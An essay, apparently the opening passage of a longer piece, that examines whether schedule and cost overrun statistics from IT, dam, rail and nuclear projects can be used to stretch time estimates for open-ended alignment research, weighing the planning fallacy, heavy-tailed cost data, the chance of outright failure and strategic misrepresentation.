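# Whether overrun statistics from engineering projects apply to open-ended research

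## What overrun statistics measure

Large projects tend to finish late and over budget, and researchers have measured these overruns for decades. Their records now cover thousands of software systems, dams, railways, roads and power stations, and include both the planners' estimate at approval and the actual result for each project. Governments use these figures, and in 2004 the UK's Department for Transport used data from completed transport projects to set "optimism bias uplifts", percentages that planners add to the expected cost of a new road or railway.

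Some people who plan research stretch their estimates in a similar way, including in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. If an alignment researcher says that an agenda (a connected programme of research questions pursued toward one stated goal) needs eight years, a planner might add half and read it as twelve. Some of the averages in the project records are close to that increase. But a dam is a specified object that somebody has agreed to build, whereas open-ended research has no result specified in advance, and the result may turn out to be unachievable. Before stretching the estimate, it helps to know what the overrun figures measure and which efforts went into them.

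### The ratio and its vocabulary

The overrun ratio is a project's actual time or cost divided by the estimate made at approval. A bridge with an approved schedule of four years that opens after six has a schedule ratio of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, an overrun of 50%. If its approved budget was £100 million and it cost £110 million, its cost ratio is 1.1.

An overrun statistic depends on the start and end points chosen for the measurement. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) measures from when the main financiers and decision-makers approve a dam to when it reaches full commercial operation. Starting from an earlier estimate can change the result considerably. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) compares the costs of rail projects with the estimates in their successive business cases. The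 average cost overrun was 30% against the last business case and 56% against the first, although the median was 19% against both.

Part of that gap may come from projects changing after the first estimate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, whose criticisms TransportXtra reported in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, complain that policy-makers have blamed optimism and deception for overruns without enough evidence. The rival school attributes overruns to changes of scope instead. The dispute hardly matters for forecasting another railway, which will probably change about as much as the last one did. It matters more for applying the ratio to a different kind of work, because the cause of the overruns has to carry over as well.

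A homeowner planning a new kitchen might add up the time for demolition, plumbing, cabinets and tiling and estimate six weeks in total. This is an inside view, a forecast built from the steps of the particular plan. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past efforts turned out, such as how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past efforts that the forecaster treats as similar. If they all took about ten weeks, and the homeowner knows this but still predicts six, the homeowner is showing the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own task will go faster than similar tasks have gone.

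Ansar and colleagues describe the outside view as choosing a reference class, working out the distribution of its outcomes, and comparing the new case with that distribution. They restrict the comparison to actions that have already concluded. This restriction is harmless for kitchen projects, because nearly everyone who starts one finishes it.

Describing efforts that may never conclude requires two more ideas, censoring and the hazard rate. An effort is censored when observation stops before it succeeds, leaving unknown whether or when it would have succeeded. A gardener who throws out a pot after three weeks without a shoot cannot tell whether the seed was dead or needed more time. The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next period, given no success so far. For someone looking for lost keys, it is fairly high while the coat pockets remain unsearched, and it drops as the likely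 places run out. An overrun ratio captures neither, because it cannot be calculated without an end date.

### The records, and which projects got in

Probably the best-known software figures come from *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011). It compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 information technology projects, 92% of them at public agencies and 83% in the United States. The average cost overrun was 27%. One project in six was an outlier, and these outliers exceeded their budgets by an average of 200% and their schedules by almost 70%.

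Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) explain in *Double Whammy* how projects got into that sample. They asked about 200 private organisations for their last 20 to 30 finished projects, and 20 organisations supplied 142. Reports by US and British government auditors supplied another 149. The remaining 1,180 came from budget forms that US federal agencies file, where a project counted as finished once it had spent 90% of its budget. This rule cut the federal set from 5,137 projects to 2,555, so about half were censored, meaning dropped as unfinished. A further cut kept only projects that ran over several years. The 90% rule could also let in projects that were still running, whose final cost and finishing date were not yet known. Budzier and Flyvbjerg give no separate rule for cancelled projects. A federal project cancelled early would generally have failed the 90% test, but the auditors' reports may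 well include some cancelled systems.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) found a similar pattern in *Overspend?*, a study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects that lasted 35 months on average. The typical project came in on budget and took 24% longer than planned. Outliers, defined as projects more than 25% over budget, made up 18% of the sample. The median outlier was 130% over budget and 41% over schedule. The data came from freedom-of-information requests to 26 US federal departments, from audit reports and from agencies' own documents. Budzier and Flyvbjerg do not say whether the sample included cancelled projects.

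The largest of these studies is also the clearest about which projects it includes. For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US government agencies. For the 4,677 with both an estimated and an actual cost, the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 and the median was 1.0, with overruns and underruns about equally common. They left out terminated projects because organisations seldom track how those end, and they say that including them would make the record worse. They also took data only from firms that kept formal records and would share them (29 of the 367 they contacted), and they suspect that such firms run their projects better than most.

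All three IT samples draw on US federal records, and the same two researchers worked on each, so the samples should not count as independent confirmations.

For construction, Ansar and colleagues collected data on 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by 96% on average, with a median overrun of 27%. Among the 239 dams with schedule data, the average delay was 44%, or 2.3 years, and the median was 27%, or 1.7 years. Eight in ten finished late. The sample includes every large dam for which the researchers could find reliable figures, but it excludes dams that were never completed. Construction took 8.6 years on average, so dams are closer in duration to an eight-year research agenda than typical software projects are.

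Other energy projects show broadly similar overruns. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydro-electric scheme, gives an average schedule overrun of 42% for such dams, with a median of 27%, and finds that only nuclear power projects run significantly later. In the nuclear data behind *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), one project in five had a schedule overrun of more than 100%. Researchers at Boston University have since compiled data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. On average, these cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* (2025). That delay cannot be converted into a multiplier without the planned durations.

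### Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays

The planner is asking about years, but most of the well-known overrun figures measure cost. Schedule and cost overruns follow different patterns even within one sample. For the 1,471 IT projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg report an average schedule overrun of 55% across the whole set and 68% among the outliers, compared with cost overruns of 27% and 197%. If about 17% of projects were outliers, these averages imply that the other 83% came in roughly 8% under budget on average, but about 52% late. The outliers therefore account for all of the average cost overrun and very little of the average delay.

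A project's cost overrun doesn't predict its delay well. Ansar and colleagues measured the correlation between the two for dams and found it was just 0.17 (after transforming both ratios to reduce their skew). Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that cost and schedule performance tend to be highly correlated, but that is a general remark, so the measured figure deserves more weight, at least for dams. One plausible reason for the weak correlation is that a project in trouble can hire more people and buy more equipment, which raises its cost much more than its duration.

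The 27% average overrun for IT projects is a cost figure, so adding it to a timetable is a mistake even for an IT project. The schedule figure from the same sample is 55%.

### When the average does not settle

Cost figures have another problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, once the cost ratio passes 2, overruns follow a power law. Under a power law, the share of projects beyond a given ratio falls by the same factor every time the ratio doubles:

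P(ratio > x) = (x / x₀)^(−a), for x above x₀

Here x₀ is the point where the tail begins, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail, with more extreme cases. The average ratio among projects in the tail is x₀ × a / (a − 1), which grows without limit as a falls toward 1.

The case a = 1 shows why. Each doubling of the ratio then halves the number of projects beyond it. Projects that cost between four and eight times their budgets are half as numerous as those that cost between two and four times, but their ratios are twice as large, so both groups add the same amount to the total. The same holds for each further doubling, so the total grows without limit. Any sample still has an average, but when a is 1 or less, that average tends to rise as more projects are added, so it is not a stable multiplier.

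For IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a density exponent of 2.3. The density exponent is always one higher than the tail exponent, so a is 1.3. Because this is above 1, the average exists on their own best fit. The variance does not, since that would need a above 2. Yet they conclude that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist". A footnote bases this conclusion on the far tail alone. When they fit only the projects beyond a cut-off between 7.1 and 18.8 times budget, the density exponent is below 2, so a is below 1. That seems weak evidence for so strong a claim. They tried cut-offs as high as 45, but above 18.8 the density exponent is no longer below 2, and few projects are left to fit.

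Even the weaker result makes the average hard to estimate. With a at 1.3, the average project in the tail costs about 8.7 times its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues refitted the curve to thousands of resampled versions of their data, and the density exponent varied around 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. With x₀ held at 2, the tail average is about 15 times budget if the exponent is one standard deviation lower, and less than 6 times if it is one standard deviation higher. Halving the error in an average takes roughly twenty times as many projects when a is 1.3, instead of the usual four. One small job in the sample, budgeted at $1,500, cost $425,000, which alone adds about 0.06 to the mean ratio of all 4,677 projects.

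The published averages vary between datasets. The mean cost overrun was 27% in the set of 1,471 IT projects and 80% in the set of 4,677. Oxford Global Projects got 42% from 5,303 projects, after trimming the top and bottom 5% to limit the effect of extreme cases. A different mix of projects may explain some of the variation, since the 4,677 were much smaller on average than the 1,471. But the median overrun was zero in both of the larger sets.

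Exponents reported under the two conventions can't be compared directly. Budzier and Flyvbjerg give an exponent of 2.1 for the 1,471 projects, which is close to 2.3, but theirs is a tail exponent and describes a much thinner tail, whose average and variance both exist. Their estimate comes from a rough manual fit.

The problem is milder for schedules. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects and found a density exponent of 3.3, so a is 2.3 and the average is well defined. The fitted curves imply that about 12% of projects that at least double their budgets exceed ten times budget, while about 2.5% of those that at least double their schedules exceed ten times schedule. Ansar and colleagues also found a thinner tail for dam schedules than for dam costs, and the nuclear data show the same pattern. A planner may therefore reasonably speak of an average delay for finished projects,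 even while doubting that an average cost overrun means much.

### Eight years, on the schedule figures

The table applies the schedule ratios to an eight-year estimate. The last three rows use figures from Oxford Global Projects. It measured from approval of the final business case to actual opening and trimmed its means as before.

| Finished projects | Mean | Median or typical | 80th percentile |
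|---|---|---|---|
| IT, the set of 1,471 | 12.4 years | not reported | not reported |
| Public-sector IT, the set of 1,355 | not reported | 9.9 | not reported |
| Large dams (239) | 11.5 | 10.2 | not reported |
| Rail (133) | 10.2 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Roads (340) | 9.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| IT (1,318) | 10.2 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

Twelve years is later than every median here and every mean but one. If the agenda overran as railways and dams do, it would have an even chance of finishing within about ten years and a four-in-five chance of finishing within nearly thirteen. Individual organisations can do far worse. In a study by Little, cited by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as planned on average. At that rate, an eight-year plan would take sixteen years.

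Twelve is thus a defensible, slightly cautious reading for the kind of work in these records. Nearly all of that work was finished or close to it, and leaving out cancelled projects makes the record look better than it should. The planners could also describe the finished dam or payroll system at approval, which someone writing an eight-year research agenda often cannot do for its results.

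## The case for applying them to research

People who favour applying overrun figures to research accept that a researcher often cannot describe the result in advance. They argue that the figures mostly measure how people forecast, and that researchers forecast as everyone else does. On this view, a researcher who estimates eight years is making the same mistake as an engineer who estimates four, and a planner can correct both estimates the same way.

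### Why the error should follow the forecaster

*Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), traced the planning fallacy to the way people build a forecast. A forecaster imagines the steps of the plan and estimates how long they will take. Any single strike, late delivery or storm is unlikely, so the forecaster leaves it out, but the chance that at least one of them happens may be large. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 20 finish on time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

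This explanation is not specific to construction or software. Research plans have steps too, and Kahneman and Tversky describe scientists as "notoriously prone to underestimate the time required to complete a project", even after missing many earlier schedules. They give no data on scientists, but they cite a study of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take.

The costs of developing two very different technologies may be hard to compare directly, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. Those percentages depend on how realistic the planning was, and planners in different fields share many of the same habits. This is probably the best theoretical argument for multiplying a research estimate by the overrun ratio from engineering projects.

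However, Kahneman and Tversky listed predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found among "essentially unique" problems, where the expert has little or no data on similar cases and must rely on the details of this one. Alignment research probably includes both problems of this kind and problems with a usable record of similar cases. A two-year plan to build a particular testing tool looks like an ordinary development project, while a plan to find a general solution to alignment looks more like the search for a cure.

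### What the experiments found

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it, and also to give dates for if everything went as well as it possibly could and as poorly as it possibly could. They then compared the predictions with the submission dates recorded by the course coordinator.

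On average, the students predicted they would need 33.9 days and took 55.5. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and just under half finished by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted when the records ended two semesters later. Counting each of them at eight months, which is roughly two semesters, would raise the average time taken to about 75 days.

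The students were near the end of their projects, and a thesis is a well-defined result that a student can usually submit even if the experiment found nothing. The study is therefore better evidence about writing up research than about making a discovery.

The ratio for the theses was 55.5 ÷ 33.9 = 1.64, which is close to the planner's 1.5. It varied considerably across the other tasks that Buehler and colleagues studied:

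| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Ratio | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 29.7% |
| Coursework due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37.1% |
| Chores and other personal tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 42.5% |
| School project, deadline stated before predicting | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29.3% |

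Every ratio is above 1, and fewer than half of the tasks in each row finished on time. People underestimated chores by as much as coursework, as one would expect if the error came from the forecaster. *Backward planning*, a later study of completion-time predictions, lists other research in which people underestimated how long personal, academic and work-related tasks would take.

But the size of the error varied. Students overran by 84% on coursework in one study and by 18% on school projects in another. Deadlines probably explain some of the difference. In the coursework study, students with deadlines had an average of 12.9 days and finished in 11.0. In the school-project study, they had 8.2 days and finished in 6.7. Both groups finished shortly before their deadlines, so a later deadline left more room to slip. Research agendas seldom have deadlines as firm as a student's, which is a reason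 to expect long delays, but also a reason not to apply the students' overrun ratios to research.

Overruns on large projects also vary by type. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other project types and found that IT had a distinctly higher cost risk. If overruns depended only on the forecaster, they should differ much less between types. Research may well share the tendency to run late, but that is weak support for applying a particular multiplier to it.

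### Why experience does not correct it

Experience of delays may not teach researchers to allow for them. The students already had such experience. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, they reported finishing 68% of their earlier projects later than expected.

To see how people use this experience, the psychologists asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about possible problems. The students then described one time they had finished late and one time a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for their friends'. The students remembered being late but blamed it on something unlikely to happen again.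 They may sometimes have been right, since they chose which occasions to describe and could have picked unusual ones.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, and were told to keep this in mind. They still underestimated, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. Others also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time.

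Supporters can reasonably take this as an argument for a fixed correction. If people discount their own record when left to themselves, a planner who applies it for them should remove some of the bias. But the reminder did not make individual predictions more accurate. They were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who had no reminder, because more of them were now too late instead of too early. A multiplier could similarly make a large set of research forecasts right on average without helping anyone tell which agenda will take longest.

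A forecast that simply followed the students' history would have been far too pessimistic, because they did this assignment much earlier than they remembered doing similar ones. The unprompted group predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict how long that group would take, and these observers said 8.5 days. A planner who stretches a researcher's estimate is in much the same position as those observers.

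More detailed planning does not seem to solve the problem. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment, also by Buehler's group, in which some people wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The length and care of a research proposal may therefore be poor reasons to trust its timetable. The essay recommends the outside view instead, but only for a task that is "broadly similar" to earlier ones. Researchers can reply that their work is not.

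### "Our project is different"

Planners of conventional projects say this too. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) discusses the A-Train project, whose forecasters claimed that projects are unique and can't be compared, even with benchmarks. The paper accepts that each infrastructure project has its own location and design, but replies that "Statistical similarity is all that is needed for statistical prediction". Two railways can cross different terrain and still exceed their budgets by similar amounts. A supporter would add that an alignment agenda doesn't need to resemble a railway in any other respect. However, researchers established the similarity between railways by collecting data on them, and the reply only works for research once somebody has collected such data on research projects.

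Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, examined whether managers who call their projects unique do worse. They interviewed managers of 219 completed IT projects at 34 organisations, nearly all of them private. Each manager rated from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun (95% confidence interval, about one to nine). At that rate, the average overrun would be about 45 percentage points higher for projects rated ten than for projects rated one.

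The gap was wider for extreme overruns, which they defined as 76% or more. Using a fitted curve, they estimated the risk at 37% for a project rated ten and 1% for a project rated one. Their printed coefficients for the curve give about 30% instead of 37%, but the difference between the two ratings is large either way.

*The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, checks whether the projects really were unique by comparing the 59 that scored seven or more with 6,219 others. It reports that for each of the 59, the same organisation or industry had already carried out a similar project. One manager had given a ten to installing a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. His company already ran that package at nearly 1,000 other sites, but nobody had installed it in that country before.

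A researcher's claim that no comparison applies deserves suspicion. An agenda that is new to its own team may still resemble work that other teams have tried, and a researcher who has never looked for precedents can't know that there are none.

The evidence is much weaker on how late research will be. Among the 108 projects with schedule data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no correlation between perceived uniqueness and delay. They interviewed managers after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The researchers think it more likely that managers believed the project was unique before it went badly, but acknowledge that their statistics cannot rule out the reverse.

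A more basic limitation is that none of the 59 projects was really new, so the study can only show what happens when managers wrongly believe that their project is unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the outside view would be "both impossible and irrelevant" for a truly unique project. They doubt that such projects exist, but they accept loose precedents. When someone suggested mobile texting as a unique project, for instance, others pointed to the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine, and the researchers agreed. The history of the telegraph might help to predict how quickly people would take up texting, but it would be much less useful for estimating how long the software would take to write.

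Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest breaking a project that has no close precedent into parts and looking for precedents for each part. A project leader at a bank told them that teams with seemingly unique programmes could still ask other teams how long it took to set up a test environment. An alignment researcher could do the same for hiring staff, obtaining computing time or building a dataset. This would improve the estimate for the routine parts of an agenda, but the part that depends on a new idea would still have no precedent.

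### The engineering figure as a minimum

Another argument is that research does differ from engineering, but in a way that makes delays worse. An engineer planning a dam has drawings, a survey of the site and many finished dams to learn from. If engineers run late even with this help, researchers who lack a blueprint should run at least as late. The engineering ratio would then be a lower bound, and the planner should read an eight-year estimate as twelve years or more.

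The Swedish government has used similar reasoning. In 2004, the official in charge of decommissioning the country's nuclear power stations needed to know how much to charge the industry for the work, which would take decades. Consultants had estimated the risk of a cost overrun, but he noticed that their figure was lower than the one Flyvbjerg had published for ordinary roads and railways. This made no sense to him, because people had been building transport links for centuries and almost nobody had decommissioned a reactor. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, he proposed using the transport figures as a "floor", charging the industry on that basis, and adjusting the payments as evidence came in. Sweden adopted the approach as national policy.

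Overrun statistics from engineering projects are easier to defend as a minimum for research overruns than as a forecast of them. A minimum requires only that research do no better than construction. But this depends on the premise that overruns grow with novelty, which is easy to overlook.

The premise that novel projects have higher overrun ratios needs to be checked against data, because an overrun ratio depends on the estimate as well as the outcome. Suppose an engineering project and a research project both take twelve years. If the engineer estimated eight years and the researcher, expecting trouble, estimated twelve, only the engineering project has overrun. Novelty makes work take longer, but it raises the ratio only if forecasters fail to allow for the extra time. The thesis students allowed for some of it when asked for worst-case dates, and measured against those dates their average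 ratio fell from 1.64 to 1.14. The Swedish case can't be used to check the premise, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues report no final costs to compare with the floor.

Even if the premise is true, the floor gives the planner no upper limit. "At least twelve years" is consistent with fifteen years, fifty, or never. Sweden could accept this because it could raise the payments later. The floor is less useful to a planner who has to choose between two agendas now, since the same minimum ratio applies to both.

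### Kahneman's textbook

Supporters of the outside view most often cite an example from Kahneman's own work. In the 1970s, he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision-making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team had met weekly for about a year, and had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, when he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

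Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

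With two years as the team's estimate, the overrun ratio was 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Adding half to the estimate would have given three years, and doubling it only four. The other teams that finished took seven to ten years, which is 3.5 to 5 times what Kahneman's team expected. Their own overrun ratios are unknown because Fox remembered how long they took but didn't say how long they had planned to take.

All of this fits the idea that engineering ratios are a minimum for less predictable work. But it is one project, and the figures for the other teams come from one man's memory. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. The failure rate is also uncertain. In another published version of the story, Fox again says that about 40% gave up, but the text then describes the team's prospects as "an even chance of failure". Fox's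 low rating of the team might explain the higher figure, or the 40% may have been rounded up.

The textbook team also had a more definite goal than most open-ended research has. Other teams had produced similar curricula, and everyone knew what a finished draft would look like. If 40% of such teams gave up, it would be surprising for research agendas with less definite goals to nearly always succeed.

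Fox's answer differs from the planner's correction in an important way. He did not multiply the team's two years by anything. He ignored their estimate and reported how long similar work had taken. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the average for similar cases and moving towards the expert's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved informative. The simplest version is:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

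r measures how well experts' estimates have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If r is 0, two agendas in the same reference class get the same forecast, even if one researcher said four years and the other sixteen. A multiplier of 1.5 would turn those estimates into six and twenty-four years, which makes sense only if the researchers can tell a short agenda from a long one. The thesis students' predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, but the students were forecasting only the last few weeks of a project.

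Fox also gave Kahneman two numbers, a duration and a failure rate, and a good outside view of research would need both. Suppose that 60% of teams finish, and that their finishing times are spread evenly between seven and ten years. The chance of having a textbook is zero for the first seven years, reaches 50% after nine and a half, and stops rising at 60% after ten. No date gives an 80% chance of a textbook, whereas the planner could name a date by which 80% of railways would open. Extending an eight-year estimate to twelve years moves the expected finish but still assumes that the work will succeed.

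## The case against applying them to research

Opponents of the practice object first to the assumption that the work will succeed. Their argument has four steps:

1. An overrun ratio needs an end date.
2. When a government approves a bridge, or a company a payroll system, the engineers already know that such a thing is possible. Only the time and cost are uncertain.
3. When a funder approves open-ended research, nobody knows whether the result is possible.
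4. Multiplying the researcher's estimate therefore answers "how late?", when the larger question is "whether?"

### A result that may not exist

An overrun ratio needs an end date because it compares the estimate with the final result. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. It used the estimate made at the decision to build and the actual cost at completion, so it could not include unfinished projects. Unfinished projects still provide some information. A project planned for four years and now in its tenth without a result will have a schedule ratio of more than 2 if it ever finishes. A planner could learn something from many such lower bounds, but the published averages mostly leave them out.

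Engineering projects do fail outright, but seldom because the goal turns out to be impossible. Companies cancel software systems and governments abandon half-built dams, often because the money runs out or a new minister wants something else. When one organisation cancels a payroll system, others go on using similar ones. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, also quotes Kahneman's remark that sponsors rarely abandon a project merely because it is late or over budget.

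Some of the most notorious overruns ended with a working result. *Planning Fallacy* lists Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late, and the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that arrived 54 months late and cost $19 billion instead of $7 billion. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. Three famous cases can't show how often projects fail, but they do show that planners can underestimate a building's cost by a factor of more than 14 and still be right that it can be built.

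However, feasibility is a matter of degree, and it doesn't neatly separate engineering from research. A first commercial fusion power station would be an engineering project with a budget and a site but no working precedent. Researchers who repeat a known experiment with cheaper equipment already know that the experiment can work. In an alignment agenda, researchers may know that they can build a dataset without knowing whether the method they hope to test on it exists.

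Research sometimes never reaches its goal. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. A geometer who had allowed a year to find one would have no overrun ratio, because there would be no completion time to compare with the estimate.

It does not follow that "whether" is always the larger question. Let p be the eventual-success probability, the chance that an effort ever reaches its goal, and let F(t) be the share of successful efforts that have succeeded by year t. Then:

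P(result by year t) = p × F(t)

Multiplying the estimate stretches F, the distribution of finishing times among agendas that succeed, over a longer period, but doesn't change p, the share that ever succeed. Suppose half of all agendas of some kind ever succeed, and the successful ones are equally likely to finish at any time between four and twelve years, with an average of eight. A multiplier of 1.5 changes the range to between six and eighteen years and the average to twelve, but p is still one half.

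| Chance of a result by | Original estimate | Multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 25% | 8% |
| Year 12 | 50% | 25% |
| Year 18 | 50% | 50% |

The multiplier cuts the chance of having the result within eight years by two-thirds, but makes no difference to the chance of having it within eighteen. Opponents are right that the multiplier leaves out p, and a planner who forgets p will double every figure in this table. Whether the multiplier or p matters more depends on the planner's deadline.

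### Estimates written to win approval

Opponents also doubt that researchers run late for the same reasons as engineers. Some engineering overruns may reflect strategic misrepresentation, which Flyvbjerg defines as deliberately distorting information for a strategic purpose. A promoter who expects a railway to cost £3 billion might tell the government £2 billion because it would reject the higher figure, whereas an optimist would sincerely believe the £2 billion estimate.

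Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 86% of the 258 transport projects they studied cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28%. They reasoned that honest errors would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. They conclude in their abstract that lying best explains the pattern, but say later in the paper that they have not given final proof. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) uses the same point about experience to reject optimism as the single, primary cause.

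That inference is weaker than it looks, because optimism also pushes errors in one direction and forecasters may fail to learn from experience. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the second point in a 2003 debate with Flyvbjerg in the *Harvard Business Review*. The students who kept missing their own predicted dates are evidence for it.

Testimony from the people involved is more convincing. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer replied that nothing would be built if engineers gave the true costs. The architect Jean Nouvel said that in France, three out of four initial budgets have no technical basis and are sums that politicians could accept. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes two interview studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters discussed deliberate misrepresentation.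 These accounts show that it happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

Comparing road and rail projects gives a rough idea of how much competition for approval adds to overruns. States receive most US highway money through a formula, while promoters of large rail, bridge and tunnel schemes more often have to win a public vote. On average, roads cost 20.4% more than estimated and rail projects 44.7% more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that competition for approval explains the difference. If it explained the whole difference, it would account for about 24 of rail's 45 percentage points, but rail may also be harder to build.

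Infrastructure has other sources of overrun that much research lacks. A railway company has to buy land and manage contractors, which a theorist usually doesn't. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also lists price rises, poor design and changes of scope. The promoters of a light rail line in Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after the original plan. Flyvbjerg's side answers that promoters often leave such items out on purpose and add them once the project is under way.

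*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that overruns arose mainly between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. Most projects cost less than expected during construction, so trouble with the building work was not the main cause. Because researchers can often start soon after approval, they may have no comparable period in which costs rise before the work begins.

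Research projects change scope too, perhaps more often than engineering projects, since a researcher may discover halfway through that the original question made no sense. But the scope of research can also shrink. A team that can't prove a general result may publish a special case and stop, while a team building a bridge can't stop halfway and still have something useful.

Grant applicants are also tempted to shade their estimates. Flyvbjerg traces misrepresentation to competition for scarce funds and to forecasters whose interests differ from those of the people who pay, and both are common in research. But many grants have a fixed sum and term, so an applicant has more to gain by exaggerating the results than by understating the cost. A three-year proposal might promise five results when the applicant privately expects two. If the grant ends on schedule with three results missing, its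 overrun ratio is still 1 and doesn't reflect the exaggeration.

Laboratory announcements are closer to the infrastructure case. A company that names an early date for a breakthrough may attract investors, customers and staff, and may lose little if it misses the date. A safety team can face the opposite pressure, because stressing how hard the problem is may help it get more people and time. This reasoning is based only on incentives, and testing it would require comparing researchers' private estimates with their published ones.

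An alignment researcher who gives a colleague an estimate over lunch has much less reason to distort it than a promoter seeking approval for an engineering project. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that optimism bias and deliberate misrepresentation both contribute to low estimates, and that misrepresentation matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise treats misrepresentation as a less relevant explanation where such pressure is absent.

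A planner who believes an estimate is honest should therefore remove the part of the multiplier that comes from misrepresentation. If misrepresentation accounts for a third of the excess in a ratio of 1.5, the remaining ratio is 1.33, and an eight-year estimate becomes 10.7 years instead of twelve. If it accounts for two-thirds, the ratio is 1.17 and the forecast is 9.3 years. This subtraction may be too simple, however. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which people with more power were also more prone to cognitive biases, and he argues that the two kinds of bias amplify each other instead of just adding up.

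Some error would almost certainly remain, because students underestimated how long their coursework and chores would take even though they had no contract to win. But they may have wanted to make a good impression. A reader's comment under *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. This evidence is third-hand, but it suggests that a planner should ask who was going to see an estimate before deciding how much to increase it.

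The possibility of dishonest bids also weakens the argument that the engineering ratio is a minimum for research. If promoters' dishonestly low bids raise the railway ratio, and researchers estimate honestly, research could have a lower ratio even though it is harder to plan.

### One agenda, three reference classes

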